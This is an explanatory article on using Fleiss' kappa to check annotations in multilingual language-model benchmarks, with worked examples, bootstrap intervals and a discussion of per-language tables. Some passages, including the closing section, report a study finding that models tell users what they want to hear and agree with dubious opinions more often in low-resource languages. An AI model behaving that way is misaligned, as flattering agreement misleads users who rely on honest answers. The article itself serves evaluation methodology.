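# Fleiss' kappa as a check on benchmark questions in several languages

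## What annotators are asked when a multilingual benchmark is checked

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to score language models, the systems behind chatbots. To make a multilingual benchmark, developers either translate an English set or collect questions, often from exams, in each language. Both methods can introduce errors, such as wrong answers, garbled translations, or questions that make sense in only one country. Benchmark makers therefore often have several people, called annotators, judge the same questions, and then report how much they agreed. A common measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which equals 1 when the annotators agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. How strongly a value near 0.9 supports the benchmark's soundness depends first of all on what the annotators had to decide.

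An item is one question in one language with its answer options. An invented English item reads "In which season is the Earth closest to the Sun?", with the options (A) spring, (B) summer, (C) autumn and (D) winter. The Earth comes closest in early January, so a question-writer in London sets the answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, to D. A translator then produces Swahili and Thai versions without changing the key. This is a problem in Swahili, because early January falls in the hot season in Dar es Salaam, which is south of the equator. D still works in Thai, because early January falls in the cool season in Bangkok, but the Thai year has a hot, a rainy and a cool season, so the translator has to borrow spring and autumn from elsewhere.

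### Four tasks that share a name

Three annotators in each city now check the item. Papers use "validation" for at least four different jobs the annotators might do. The labels in the table are also invented.

| Task | English (London) | Swahili (Dar es Salaam) | Thai (Bangkok) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question blind | B, B, B | B, B, B | D, B, D |
| Approve D as the answer? | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, yes | yes, yes, yes |
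| Is the translation faithful? | (no translation) | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no |
| Does it need local knowledge? | no, no, no | yes, yes, yes | no, yes, no |

The Londoners all pick summer, because it is warm and the Sun feels near. When they see the answer key, they remember the fact and approve the key. All three annotators in Dar es Salaam also pick summer, perhaps for the same bad reason, but it is correct there. Two of them still approve D, because they guess that the question is about Europe. One annotator in Bangkok objects that the question uses seasons from elsewhere.

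Blind answering means that annotators choose an option without seeing the answer key or each other's choices. For *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark in Lao, three annotators independently labelled the correct answer to 500 sampled items and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87. For *UrduMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 17,565 Urdu exam questions that came without answers and gave each to two annotators. They kept a question only if both annotators chose the same option and neither flagged it or marked it unsure. This left 14,459 questions, with the agreed option serving as the key for each.

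Approving a proposed answer takes less work, because the annotator only has to check it for errors. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) tests whether models carry knowledge from one language into another, using question–answer pairs written by an automated pipeline. Three annotators checked a sample of pairs for four faults, such as an answer that the source document does not support. The researchers set aside the 1.2% of pairs on which the annotators disagreed, and 95.2% of the rest passed. Tabassum and colleagues likewise had annotators verify the published answers to the half of the *UrduMMLU* questions that came from Urdu websites. Their agreement figure covers only the other half, the exam questions.

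Annotators can judge a translation without knowing the answer to the question. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, two annotators for each of 38 languages marked "agree", "partially agree" or "disagree" on whether the translation kept the intended sensitivity and logical structure of the English. For *BURMESE-SAN* (2026), three bilingual checkers compared the English and Burmese texts, checking among other things whether the translation omitted anything and whether it kept the meaning.

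The remaining task is sorting items into categories. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is based on MMLU, a widely used English set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. At least three annotators read each of 2,850 English questions and marked whether a correct answer depended on cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. The researchers then copied these labels to the matching questions in 41 other languages, including Swahili. Checking and editing translations was a separate task with its own instructions. Copying labels can miss differences between language versions. In the invented item, three Londoners see only astronomy and mark "no", and the Swahili version gets the same label even though three readers in Dar es Salaam would have marked it "yes".

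### Agreement on one task is not evidence about another

In the invented check, the Swahili annotators all agree, correctly, that the translation is faithful, but the answer key is still wrong for them. A benchmark with many such items could have an excellent kappa for translation and still have many errors in its Swahili answer key.

*XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) translated an English test of everyday cause and effect into 11 languages, including Swahili and Thai. Each language had one translator, and the 11 translators answered the English items before translating them. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.921 on the 100 validation items and 0.911 on the 500 test items. Those are high values for blind answering, but they measure agreement only on the English text, because the translations did not exist yet. *XCOPA* also reports a percentage for each language, such as 99.0% for Swahili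 and 98.2% for Thai on the test items. Each percentage is the share of one translator's answers to the English items that matched the majority of the 11, so it is not a score for the translation.

Four native speakers of Italian answered the translated Italian items, with kappas of 0.926 and 0.917. This agreement is some evidence that Italian readers could follow the questions, since a garbled translation would probably have made their answers disagree more. It is much weaker evidence that the translation is faithful, because four people can agree on the answer to a clear question that means something different from the English original. This was the only check on translated text, and it covered one of the 11 languages.

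Sometimes one table reports agreement on two different tasks. *MPR-GUI* (2025), a benchmark about reading phone screens, reports agreement for six languages in one table, with six annotators per language. In English, the annotators judged whether the questions met the task requirements. In Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai, they judged whether the translated text was faithful to what the screenshot showed. The English and Thai kappas therefore measure agreement on different tasks as well as in different languages.

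A small change in the question can greatly affect kappa. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators per language answer two closely related questions about the same 100 items. One was whether the item was culturally sensitive, with "no" reserved for items free of any cultural, geographic or dialect cue. The other was which kind of knowledge a person needs to answer correctly (regional, cultural, dialect or none). Kappa was lower on the second question, falling from 0.83 to 0.67 in Estonian, from 0.77 to 0.48 in Swedish and from 0.72 to 0.33 in Lithuanian. Some of the fall presumably comes from having four categories instead of two. But if agreement on one sorting question is such a poor guide to agreement on a similar one, it can hardly be used as evidence of agreement about answers or translations.

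### Reliability, accuracy and validity

Reliability is the degree to which annotators who follow the same instructions give the same labels. Agreement coefficients such as kappa measure only reliability. Accuracy is the degree to which the labels match an answer established by other means, here by astronomy. Validity is the degree to which a label or benchmark score captures what it is meant to.

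The blind answers to the invented item show how reliability differs from accuracy. All three Londoners give the same wrong answer, so their reliability on this item is perfect and their accuracy is zero. The annotators in Bangkok agree less, but two of the three are right. Validity depends on what the item measures when the benchmark is used. Suppose the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model knows astronomy in Swahili. A model that works out that January is hot in Dar es Salaam loses the point, while a model that repeats the answer from English-language websites gains it. The Swahili score then partly measures familiarity with the northern hemisphere, even if the translation is faithful and the annotators all agree on the answer.

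In their survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, still a standard reference, Artstein and Poesio (2008) treat reliability as a precondition for validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the data. But reliability does not guarantee validity, they argue, because two observers of the same event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. The three Londoners are in that position. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. If annotators are told to mark "needs local knowledge" only when a question names a country, they will agree almost perfectly but put the season question in the wrong category every time.

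Low agreement can result from ambiguous questions rather than careless annotators. Ponti and colleagues examined the validation items on which at least one translator disagreed with the majority, and attributed 87.5% of these cases to ambiguity in the English question.

Accuracy also has a clearer meaning for some tasks than for others. An astronomer can settle when the Earth is closest to the Sun, but no expert can settle in the same way whether a question "needs local knowledge", because that category exists only through its definition. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, argued that there are no real experts for subjective judgments of this sort. In her view, comparing ordinary annotators with a supposed expert tests how well the written instructions convey what the expert has in mind, not how accurate the annotators are.

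### Why a raw percentage is not enough

The raw percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same label includes some agreement by chance. Two people who pick at random between "approve" and "reject" will agree half the time, and with four options they will agree a quarter of the time. The same percentage is therefore weaker evidence of reliability when annotators approve or reject an answer key than when they answer a four-option question.

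Skewed labels make this much worse. Artstein and Poesio repeat a case from Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) in which 95% of the labels are of one kind and 5% of another. Two annotators who assign labels in those proportions without looking at the items would both give the common label on 90.25% of items and both give the rare one on 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance. An observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

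In the skewed case, 90% raw agreement was no better than chance. Tabassum and colleagues also found 90.0% agreement on their Urdu exam questions, but there it reflects strong agreement beyond chance. Each question had four options, so they assumed that guessing would give 25% agreement, and correcting for this lowers the figure only to 0.866. The 90.0% excludes questions that an annotator flagged or was unsure about. The two annotators settled on an answer for about 82% of all the questions that entered annotation.

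Approving answer keys and judging translations are likely to produce skewed ratings, since most keys are right and most professional translations are acceptable. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two experts rated 300 translated samples in each of six languages on a five-point scale. The researchers counted the experts as agreeing when their scores fell in the same group, with 4 and 5 forming one group. Agreement was 99.9% for Swahili and 70.0% for Yoruba. The average Swahili scores were between 4.4 and 4.6, so most ratings must have been in the top group, and much of the agreement would have appeared even if the experts had paid little attention to each sample. They may well have been careful, but the agreement percentage cannot show whether they were.

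For *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of models' behaviour around African-language content, two Swahili speakers each decided whether to accept or revise six question templates. They agreed on all six. Because all twelve decisions were the same, the agreement expected by chance is also 100%, which leaves kappa for Swahili undefined.

### How kappa reached language research

In the mid-1990s, language researchers were only beginning to ask for proof that other people could reproduce a paper's labels. Carletta examined how studies of dialogue and discourse supplied that proof and found four unrelated measures. Some studies compared each annotator with a designated expert, and others counted agreeing pairs. One compared seven annotators with their own majority, which guarantees a score of at least 50%. None of the four measures allowed for chance agreement, so Carletta proposed that the field adopt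 kappa from content analysis, a branch of social science in which people sort texts, such as newspaper articles, into categories by set rules. Researchers there had met the problem of chance agreement decades earlier.

Computational linguists quickly took up Carletta's advice to use kappa. *Learning Micro-Planning Rules for Preventative Expressions* (1996), a study of how written instructions warn readers against doing things, cites the advice in the year it appeared. Based on kappa, it rates agreement as "substantial" on two features, where raw agreement was 93.5% and 90.7%, and "moderate" on a third, where it was 74.9%. By 2008, Artstein and Poesio described kappa as the de facto standard in computational linguistics.

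The statistic that Carletta called kappa is the one Joseph Fleiss published in 1971 for any number of annotators. Fleiss also called it kappa, but it extends a coefficient that William Scott proposed in 1955, not the original kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two annotators. Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label, while Scott and Fleiss pooled the labels of all annotators.

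## How Fleiss' kappa is computed

Fleiss' kappa is computed from a table of counts with a row for each item and a column for each category. N is the number of items, n is the number of annotators who labelled each item, and K is the number of categories. The entry n_ij is the number of annotators who assigned item i to category j.

### From a table of counts to kappa

Suppose the three annotators in Bangkok answer six Thai items blind. Item 1 is the question about the seasons, on which two of them chose D and one chose B. The other five rows are invented too.

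| Item | A | B | C | D | Agreement P_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total labels | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | |
| Share p_j | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.278 | |

The first step is to find the agreement on each item. Three annotators make three pairs, and on item 1 only the pair that chose D agrees, so the agreement is one third. For any number of annotators, the n_ij people who chose label j can be paired with each other in n_ij(n_ij − 1) ways, counting each pair in both orders, out of n(n − 1) ways in all. This gives

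P_i = Σ_j n_ij(n_ij − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The agreement for item 1 is (1 × 0 + 2 × 1)/(3 × 2) = 1/3. A unanimous item gets 1, and item 5, with three different answers, gets 0.

The second step is to average these values over the items, which here gives an observed agreement P̄ of 4.333/6 = 0.722. Artstein and Poesio point out that calculating the percentage agreement for each pair of annotators and averaging over the pairs gives the same result.

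The third step is to estimate agreement by chance. The annotators gave 18 labels in all, of which 4 were A, so the share p_A is 4/18 = 0.222. Squaring the four shares and adding them up gives the expected agreement:

P_e = Σ_j p_j² = 0.049 + 0.077 + 0.049 + 0.077 = 0.253 (before rounding the terms).

The last step puts the two together:

κ = (P̄ − P_e)/(1 − P_e) = (0.722 − 0.253)/(1 − 0.253) = 0.628.

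The numerator is the annotators' actual improvement on chance agreement, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. The formula can be easier to understand in terms of disagreement, as κ = 1 − (1 − P̄)/(1 − P_e). Pairs of annotators disagreed 27.8% of the time and would have disagreed 74.7% of the time by chance. The ratio of these rates is 0.37, so kappa is 1 − 0.37 = 0.63.

Six items are far too few for a stable kappa, because changing one of the 18 labels can shift it by 0.15. If the one annotator who chose B on the season question had chosen D instead, kappa would have been 0.775.

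Kappa is negative when annotators agree less often than they would by chance. It cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three annotators.

### Ninety unanimous items out of a hundred

A more realistic check, also invented, has 100 items with three annotators each. They agree unanimously on 90 items and split two to one on the other 10. Each split item contributes one third, so P̄ = (90 + 10/3)/100 = 0.933. If the annotators used the four options equally often, P_e is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and

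κ = (0.933 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.911.

A kappa of 0.91 can therefore mean that the annotators disagreed on one question in ten, with only 10 of the 300 labels, or 3.3%, differing from the majority on their question. To work out either figure from kappa, a reader also needs P_e and the pattern of disagreements. If all three annotators had chosen different options on each of the 10 disputed questions, the share of unanimous questions would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.867.

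Kappa also depends on the number of labels. With the original 10 two-to-one splits but only two labels, used equally often, P_e rises to 0.5 and kappa falls to 0.867. If one label is much more common than the other, P_e rises further and kappa falls again.

In the study by Thellmann and colleagues, three Estonian annotators judged whether each of 100 items was culturally sensitive. All three agreed on 91 items, so they disagreed slightly less often than the invented annotators. With two labels, the other nine items must have split two to one, which gives a P̄ of 0.94. Yet their kappa was only 0.83, well below the invented annotators' 0.91. These figures imply a P_e of about 0.65, which is high because there were only two labels and the annotators used one far more than the other.

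### What counts as chance

The formula for P_e can be pictured as drawing labels from a bag that holds all the labels the annotators gave. For each item, every annotator draws a label at random and puts it back. The probability that two annotators both draw A is p_A × p_A, and adding the same product for every category gives Σ p_j². The draws don't depend on the item, and every annotator uses the same bag.

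With two annotators, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi. Cohen's kappa instead calculates the expected chance agreement, P_e, using each annotator's own label frequencies. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, from 1954, treats all K categories as equally likely, whatever labels the annotators chose, so P_e is 1/K.

Artstein and Poesio compare these models using an example in which two annotators label 100 utterances from a dialogue as statements or requests for information. The annotators agree on 70% of the utterances, with 20 labeled as statements and 50 as requests by both. One annotator uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. The last row below gives a fourth coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, for the same counts.

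| Coefficient | Expected agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.348 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.543 | 0.344 |

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis. Like Fleiss' kappa, it calculates expected agreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, but as if two labels were drawn from the pool without putting the first one back. This makes expected agreement slightly lower, and the difference shrinks as the number of labels grows. In the example with 300 labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are both 0.911.

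The names cause confusion even in recent guides. James describes Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's kappa, and alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators have labelled every item. The table contradicts both claims, although the differences are small.

Fleiss' kappa pools all the annotators' labels to estimate chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio argue that whether to do this depends on what the researcher wants to know. Pooling the labels estimates how often any two annotators would agree by chance, while keeping each annotator's labels separate estimates it for the particular people who did the work. Makers of benchmarks usually want the first, since the three people they hired stand in for competent speakers of the language in general. The table of counts also doesn't record who gave which label, so a different three people can judge each item. *Some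 common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, treats random selection of the annotators from a larger group as a requirement, which few benchmark teams could meet.

Artstein and Poesio call it a misconception that pooling is improper when annotators have different habits, for instance when one rejects far more translations than another. Under the shared-bag model, a difference in habits counts as disagreement and lowers the coefficient, as it should. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label frequencies, so this difference lowers it less, and it is never lower than Scott's pi on the same data.

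For values near 0.9, the choice between Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa makes little difference, because two annotators who agree on almost every item must use each label about as often as each other. In another of Artstein and Poesio's examples, with three categories and 88% agreement, pi is 0.800 and Cohen's kappa is 0.801.

The choice of S can matter much more. S equals pi when annotators use all categories equally often and is higher in every other case. It also rises if researchers add categories that nobody uses. This matters little for blind answers to four-option questions, since exam-writers tend to spread the correct answers over the options. The chance-corrected figure that Tabassum and colleagues gave for *UrduMMLU* matches the formula for S, and Fleiss' formula would probably have given nearly the same value. The two formulas can give very different values when the labels are "valid"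 and "invalid" and most items are valid.

The Fleiss' kappa function in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, has a setting that replaces the pooled category shares with equal ones, which gives a version of S for several annotators. Anyone who reports "kappa" from this function should state which setting they used.

### Missing labels, ordered scales and unanimous data

The formula for P_i uses a single n, so every item needs the same number of labels. Annotators skip items, run out of time or drop out, and the usual remedy is to discard every item with a missing label. If each of three annotators independently skips 10% of the items, this leaves only about 73% of the items.

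Krippendorff's alpha can use the incomplete items. It pairs the labels each item has and weights the pairs so that each label counts once. An item with two labels still contributes, but an item with only one drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four annotators and twelve items in which 7 of the 48 labels are missing. One item has a single label, so 40 usable labels remain, and alpha is 0.743. Fleiss' kappa for only the eight complete items is 0.641. Most of the difference arises because three of the four incomplete items have two or three labels each, and the labels within each of those items agree.

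Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested the two approaches by simulation. They generated labels for 100 items from five or ten annotators, deleted some at random and compared both coefficients with the known true value. With a tenth of the labels missing, both were within 1% of the true value on average. With half missing, alpha was still within 1%, but Fleiss' kappa was about a quarter too low. With five annotators and half the labels missing, only about three items in 100 would still have all five labels.

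Deleting labels at random is the easiest test of how a coefficient handles missing data, as Zapf and colleagues acknowledge. Benchmark annotators are more likely to skip questions they find hard or badly translated. The remaining labels then come disproportionately from easy items, so alpha will overstate agreement, as any other coefficient would. It would help to know how many labels are missing in each language and whether they cluster on particular items.

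Fleiss' kappa also ignores any order among the categories. This suits answer options A to D, which have no order, but not a five-point scale of translation quality, because a 4 and a 5 count as the same disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account. In Krippendorff's example, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.815 when he treats the labels as ranks instead of names.

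The loss can be much larger with a long scale. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists judge 50 breast cancer samples on several measures, one of which, how fast the tumour cells were dividing, had ten levels. Fleiss' kappa for that measure was 0.20, which suggests poor agreement. Alpha with ordered categories was 0.81, so the pathologists had mostly chosen nearby levels. A benchmark team that uses Fleiss' kappa for quality ratings may therefore report poor agreement among people who broadly agree. But alpha for an ordered scale is not directly comparable with a Fleiss' kappa from another paper, because its value depends on how much weight the researchers gave each size of disagreement.

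When all the labels are the same, as with the Swahili templates in *AfriSyCo*, the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined. Reporting it as 1 would be a mistake, because the data contain no evidence that the annotators can tell one category from another.

### How precise a kappa from 100 items is

Benchmark makers often have annotators judge a sample of items and use the resulting kappa to describe the whole set. Another sample would have given a somewhat different kappa. To reflect this uncertainty, a 95% confidence interval gives a range, calculated by a method that captures the whole set's kappa in about 95% of samples.

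The simplest sound method is the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples. Zapf and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Draw N items at random from the N items in the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all. Each item keeps all its labels.
2. Compute kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat many times, 1,000 in their study.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

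The interval for the example with 90 unanimous items can be worked out by hand. Resamples differ mainly in the number of split items, which averages 10 and lies between 5 and 16 in about 95% of resamples. Each split item lowers kappa by about 0.009, so the interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.96. This holds P_e at 0.25, although it would shift slightly between resamples. With 400 items and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would narrow to about 0.88 to 0.94, since halving the width takes four times as many items.

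Real intervals can be wider. Thellmann and colleagues resampled their 100 items per language 5,000 times. For the question of whether an item was culturally sensitive, they found these intervals:

| Language | Fleiss' kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.92 |
| Swedish | 0.77 | 0.66 to 0.86 |
| Lithuanian | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Norwegian | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.57 |
| Danish | 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.51 |

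The Estonian interval is twice as wide as the invented one, even though the number of split items is almost the same. P_e is about 0.65, which leaves less room for agreement above chance, so each split item lowers kappa by about 0.019 instead of 0.009. On this evidence, the Estonian annotators' true kappa might be above 0.9 or not much above 0.7.

The bootstrap described here assumes that the items are independent. If five questions refer to the same reading passage, a confusing passage can cause disagreement on all five, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Resampling whole passages with all their questions corrects for this. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), a multilingual study of how benchmark scores depend on the reference answers, bootstraps its scores by resampling whole prompts, because the marked stretches of text within one prompt are not independent.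 It resamples separately within each language.

Resampling must also keep each item's labels together. Krippendorff proposed a procedure for alpha that instead draws from the table of paired labels and ignores which labels came from the same item. When Zapf and colleagues tried it on simulated sets of 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

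Even a correct bootstrap over items captures only the uncertainty from the choice of items. Every resample keeps the same annotators, so the interval does not include how much kappa would change if the team hired three other people. With only three annotators per language, the uncertainty from the choice of annotators could easily be larger.

### The variance formula in common software

Before computers made resampling practical, statisticians needed a formula for the variance of kappa to calculate a confidence interval. Fleiss published one in 1971 that turned out to be wrong. In 1979 he, John Nee and Richard Landis replaced it with a formula that is still widely used. Gwet (2020) argues in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that researchers have systematically misused the 1979 formula.

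Fleiss and his colleagues derived the 1979 formula on the assumption that annotators label at random. It is valid for testing whether agreement is better than chance, a very low bar for a benchmark, but not for estimating the precision of a kappa of 0.9, because a kappa that high means the assumption is false. The formula uses only the number of items, the number of annotators and the label shares, so two samples that match on all three get the same margin of error, even if the annotators agreed on nearly everything in one and on very little in the other.

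Gwet's alternative starts by giving every item its own kappa, κ_i = (P_i − P_e)/(1 − P_e). The average of these values is the overall kappa, and their spread shows how much it depends on which items the team happened to draw. Because the items also determine P_e, Gwet adjusts each value:

κ*_i = κ_i − 2(1 − κ)(P_e|i − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_e|i = Σ_j p_j n_ij/n.

The adjustment is larger for items whose labels are unusually common or unusually rare. The variance of kappa is then

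(1 − f)/N × Σ_i (κ*_i − κ)²/(N − 1),

where f is the fraction of the whole benchmark that the annotators judged. For a small sample from a large benchmark, f is close to 0 and can be ignored. If they judged every item, f is 1 and the variance is zero, because there are no other items in the benchmark to be uncertain about. An interval would then make sense only if the benchmark itself stood for a larger supply of similar questions.

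In the invented example with four equally used options, the adjustment is zero. The 90 unanimous items each have a κ_i of 1, and the 10 split items each have a κ_i of 0.111. The table compares the resulting intervals with those from the 1979 formula. It also includes a second invented set of 100 items, half unanimous and half split two to one. For both sets, f is set to 0.

| Invented set of 100 items | Kappa | 1979 formula | Gwet's formula |
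|---|---|---|---|
| 90 unanimous, 10 split | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| 50 unanimous, 50 split | 0.56 | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0.47 to 0.64 |

The old formula gives a margin of ±0.065 in both rows. This is too wide for the first set and too narrow for the second, so readers cannot correct for the error by assuming it always goes in one direction. Gwet's interval for the first set matches the bootstrap interval.

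Gwet also ran a simulation, with a population of 3,500 items, seven annotators, five categories and a true kappa of 0.56. For samples of 50 items, 95% intervals from the 1979 formula contained the true value only 55.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the new formula. The old formula's coverage was 60.1% with 10 items and gradually fell as the samples grew. Zapf and colleagues had already come to the same conclusion about the old intervals after simulating 81 combinations of sample size, number of annotators, number of categories and strength of agreement.

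Gwet reports that both SPSS, a widely used commercial statistics program, and the R package "rel" use the 1979 formula. The statsmodels function avoids the problem by calculating no variance, so its users get kappa with no measure of its uncertainty unless they write the bootstrap themselves. Medical researchers have been no more careful. Zapf and colleagues looked at 52 articles reporting kappa or alpha in five leading epidemiology journals. Eighteen gave no confidence interval, and only two of the rest said they had used a bootstrap.

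## Reading a table of kappas by dataset and language

Papers on multilingual benchmarks often report agreement in a table, with a row for each language and sometimes a column for each dataset. Readers can use it to judge whether the labels in each language are reliable enough, or to find the languages with the least reliable labels. To compare languages, they need to know how much of the difference between two kappas could be luck, and how much could come from the questions and the people who judged them.

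### Five languages and fifteen annotators

Thellmann and colleagues published an unusually detailed table of kappas in October 2026. They were studying when a translated English benchmark can stand in for one written in the language itself, and they needed to know which questions were culturally sensitive. For each language, they took 100 questions from benchmarks written in that language and hired three native speakers as annotators through ProZ.com, a website where translators find work. The fifteen annotators worked independently and made 1,500 judgments in total. The agreement figures use their original labels, before any review.

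| Language | Source of the 100 items | Sensitive by majority | Unanimous items (95% interval) | Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | School exams; other exam questions | 22 | 91% (85 to 96) | 0.83 (0.71 to 0.92) |
| Swedish | University entrance and licensing exams; facts about Sweden | 59 | 83% (76 to 90) | 0.77 (0.66 to 0.86) |
| Lithuanian | Exam questions | 66 | 80% (72 to 88) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.82) |
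| Norwegian | Public broadcaster's quizzes | 75 | 65% (56 to 74) | 0.44 (0.28 to 0.57) |
| Danish | Citizenship and residence tests | 97 | 84% (77 to 91) | 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.51) |

Unanimity and kappa rank the languages differently. The Danish annotators were unanimous about as often as the Swedish ones, but their kappa is far lower because they called almost every question sensitive, which makes the agreement expected by chance very high.

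The kappas fall into two groups. The intervals for Estonian, Swedish and Lithuanian all lie above 0.58, and those for Norwegian and Danish lie below it. The data therefore support the claim that every kappa in the first group is higher than every kappa in the second, but they do not support a ranking within either group. The Estonian kappa is 0.11 higher than the Lithuanian one, but the margin of error on that difference is about ±0.16. The Norwegian and Danish kappas differ by 0.19, with a margin of about ±0.32.

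These margins come from combining the half-widths of the two intervals. For Estonian and Lithuanian, the half-widths are 0.105 and 0.115, so the margin is √(0.105² + 0.115²) = 0.156. This formula works because the two samples are independent. Their errors partly cancel, so the combined margin is smaller than the sum of the half-widths, 0.22. Two intervals can therefore overlap slightly even when the difference between the kappas is statistically clear.

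### Testing whether agreement is equal

Five languages make ten pairs, and the more pairs a reader compares, the more likely it is that one of them will look different by luck. A single test of whether all the kappas could be equal avoids this problem. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, credit Fleiss with the basic approach, which uses the variance of each kappa. For G groups, the statistic is

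X² = Σ_g (κ_g − κ̄)²/v_g,

where v_g is the variance of the kappa in group g, and κ̄ is the average of the kappas weighted by 1/v_g. A precise kappa far from the average adds a lot to X², and an imprecise one adds less. If the true kappas are equal, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom.

X² for the five languages is about 30, using variances estimated from the published intervals. If the five kappas were equal, X² would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time, so they are almost certainly not all equal. For Estonian, Swedish and Lithuanian alone, X² is about 1.9, well below the corresponding threshold of 6.0.

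Honda and Ohyama developed a test for whether Gwet's AC1, an agreement coefficient that models chance differently from kappa, differs between groups. It covers two annotators who give yes-or-no labels. In simulations with two groups and no true difference, the test gave false alarms in about 5% of runs or fewer, as intended, while a simpler test they also tried did so in up to 17%.

Even the better test often misses real differences when groups are small. With 20 items per group and evenly split labels, it detected a difference between true kappas of 0.5 and 0.9 only 37% of the time. A paper that divides 100 items per language among five subjects has groups of that size, so the test could easily miss large differences there.

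The X² test also assumes that the items in each language are unrelated to those in the other languages. In a translated benchmark, a confusing English question can make annotators disagree in every language, so the kappas tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap that draws source questions along with all their language versions and computes the difference between two kappas in every resample.

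### What a difference between languages can mean

Even a statistically clear difference may have more to do with how hard the questions were to judge than with the languages. The Estonian annotators judged many exam questions in subjects such as chemistry and physics, where the need for local knowledge is usually obvious. The Norwegian annotators judged quiz questions about culture, geography and current affairs, which may have been harder to decide. For example, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether a question about a Norwegian band that was famous all over Europe requires local knowledge.

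Thellmann and colleagues used a language model's provisional labels to select a varied sample, and removed those labels before the annotators saw the questions. This is a sensible way to cover different kinds of questions, but the share of questions that receives each label, which affects kappa, then depends partly on the selection.

The bootstrap intervals also don't include the uncertainty that comes from differences between annotators. The three Norwegian annotators split on 35 items. If one of them had understood the instructions differently, that person could have dissented on all 35 while the other two agreed on everything. If the three had dissented equally often, each pair would have agreed on about 77% of the items. Observed agreement is the same in both cases, but in the first the team should talk to one annotator, and in the second it should probably rewrite the instructions. Klie,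 Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, suggest calculating agreement separately for each pair of annotators and for each label, which would distinguish the two cases. They also note that agreement tends to fall as the number of annotators per item rises, so a language with two annotators may have an advantage over one with six.

The ranking of languages can change with the question annotators are asked. When they were asked which kind of knowledge an answer required, the Lithuanian kappa fell to 0.33, and the Norwegian kappa was 0.37. The intervals overlap almost completely, so Lithuanian no longer had the large lead it had on the first question. On 13 of the 100 Lithuanian items, the three annotators gave three different answers. They seem to have found it much easier to agree that a question was culturally sensitive than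 on why.

A fairer comparison of languages would use matched questions, the same instructions and several annotators per language, preferably including some who judge items in two languages. Without these, a low kappa for one language is a good reason to look at the disputed items in that language, but weak evidence that its labels are worse than those in another.

### One figure for many languages

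Some papers report only averages across languages, so readers can't compare one language with another. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, from June 2026, reports a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.725 and mean raw agreement of 90.2% across 38 languages, but gives no figures for individual languages. The annotators were volunteers from a university community, mostly graduate students. The two people assigned to each language checked 150 translated items on each of 33 topics, or 4,950 items in all.

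The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.702 to 0.749 for kappa. The interval for a single language with 4,950 items would be about as wide, so this one probably shows how precise a typical language's kappa is. If so, it doesn't show how much the languages differ. To use invented numbers, a mean of 0.725 could come from 33 languages with a kappa of 0.80 and five with a kappa of 0.23.

The difference would matter for this study. Its main finding is that models agree with users' dubious opinions more often in languages with little training data, especially in a group of five that includes Khmer, Lao and Burmese. If the translations into those five languages were poor, garbled prompts could explain part of the effect. A separate kappa for each of the five would have given readers some warning.

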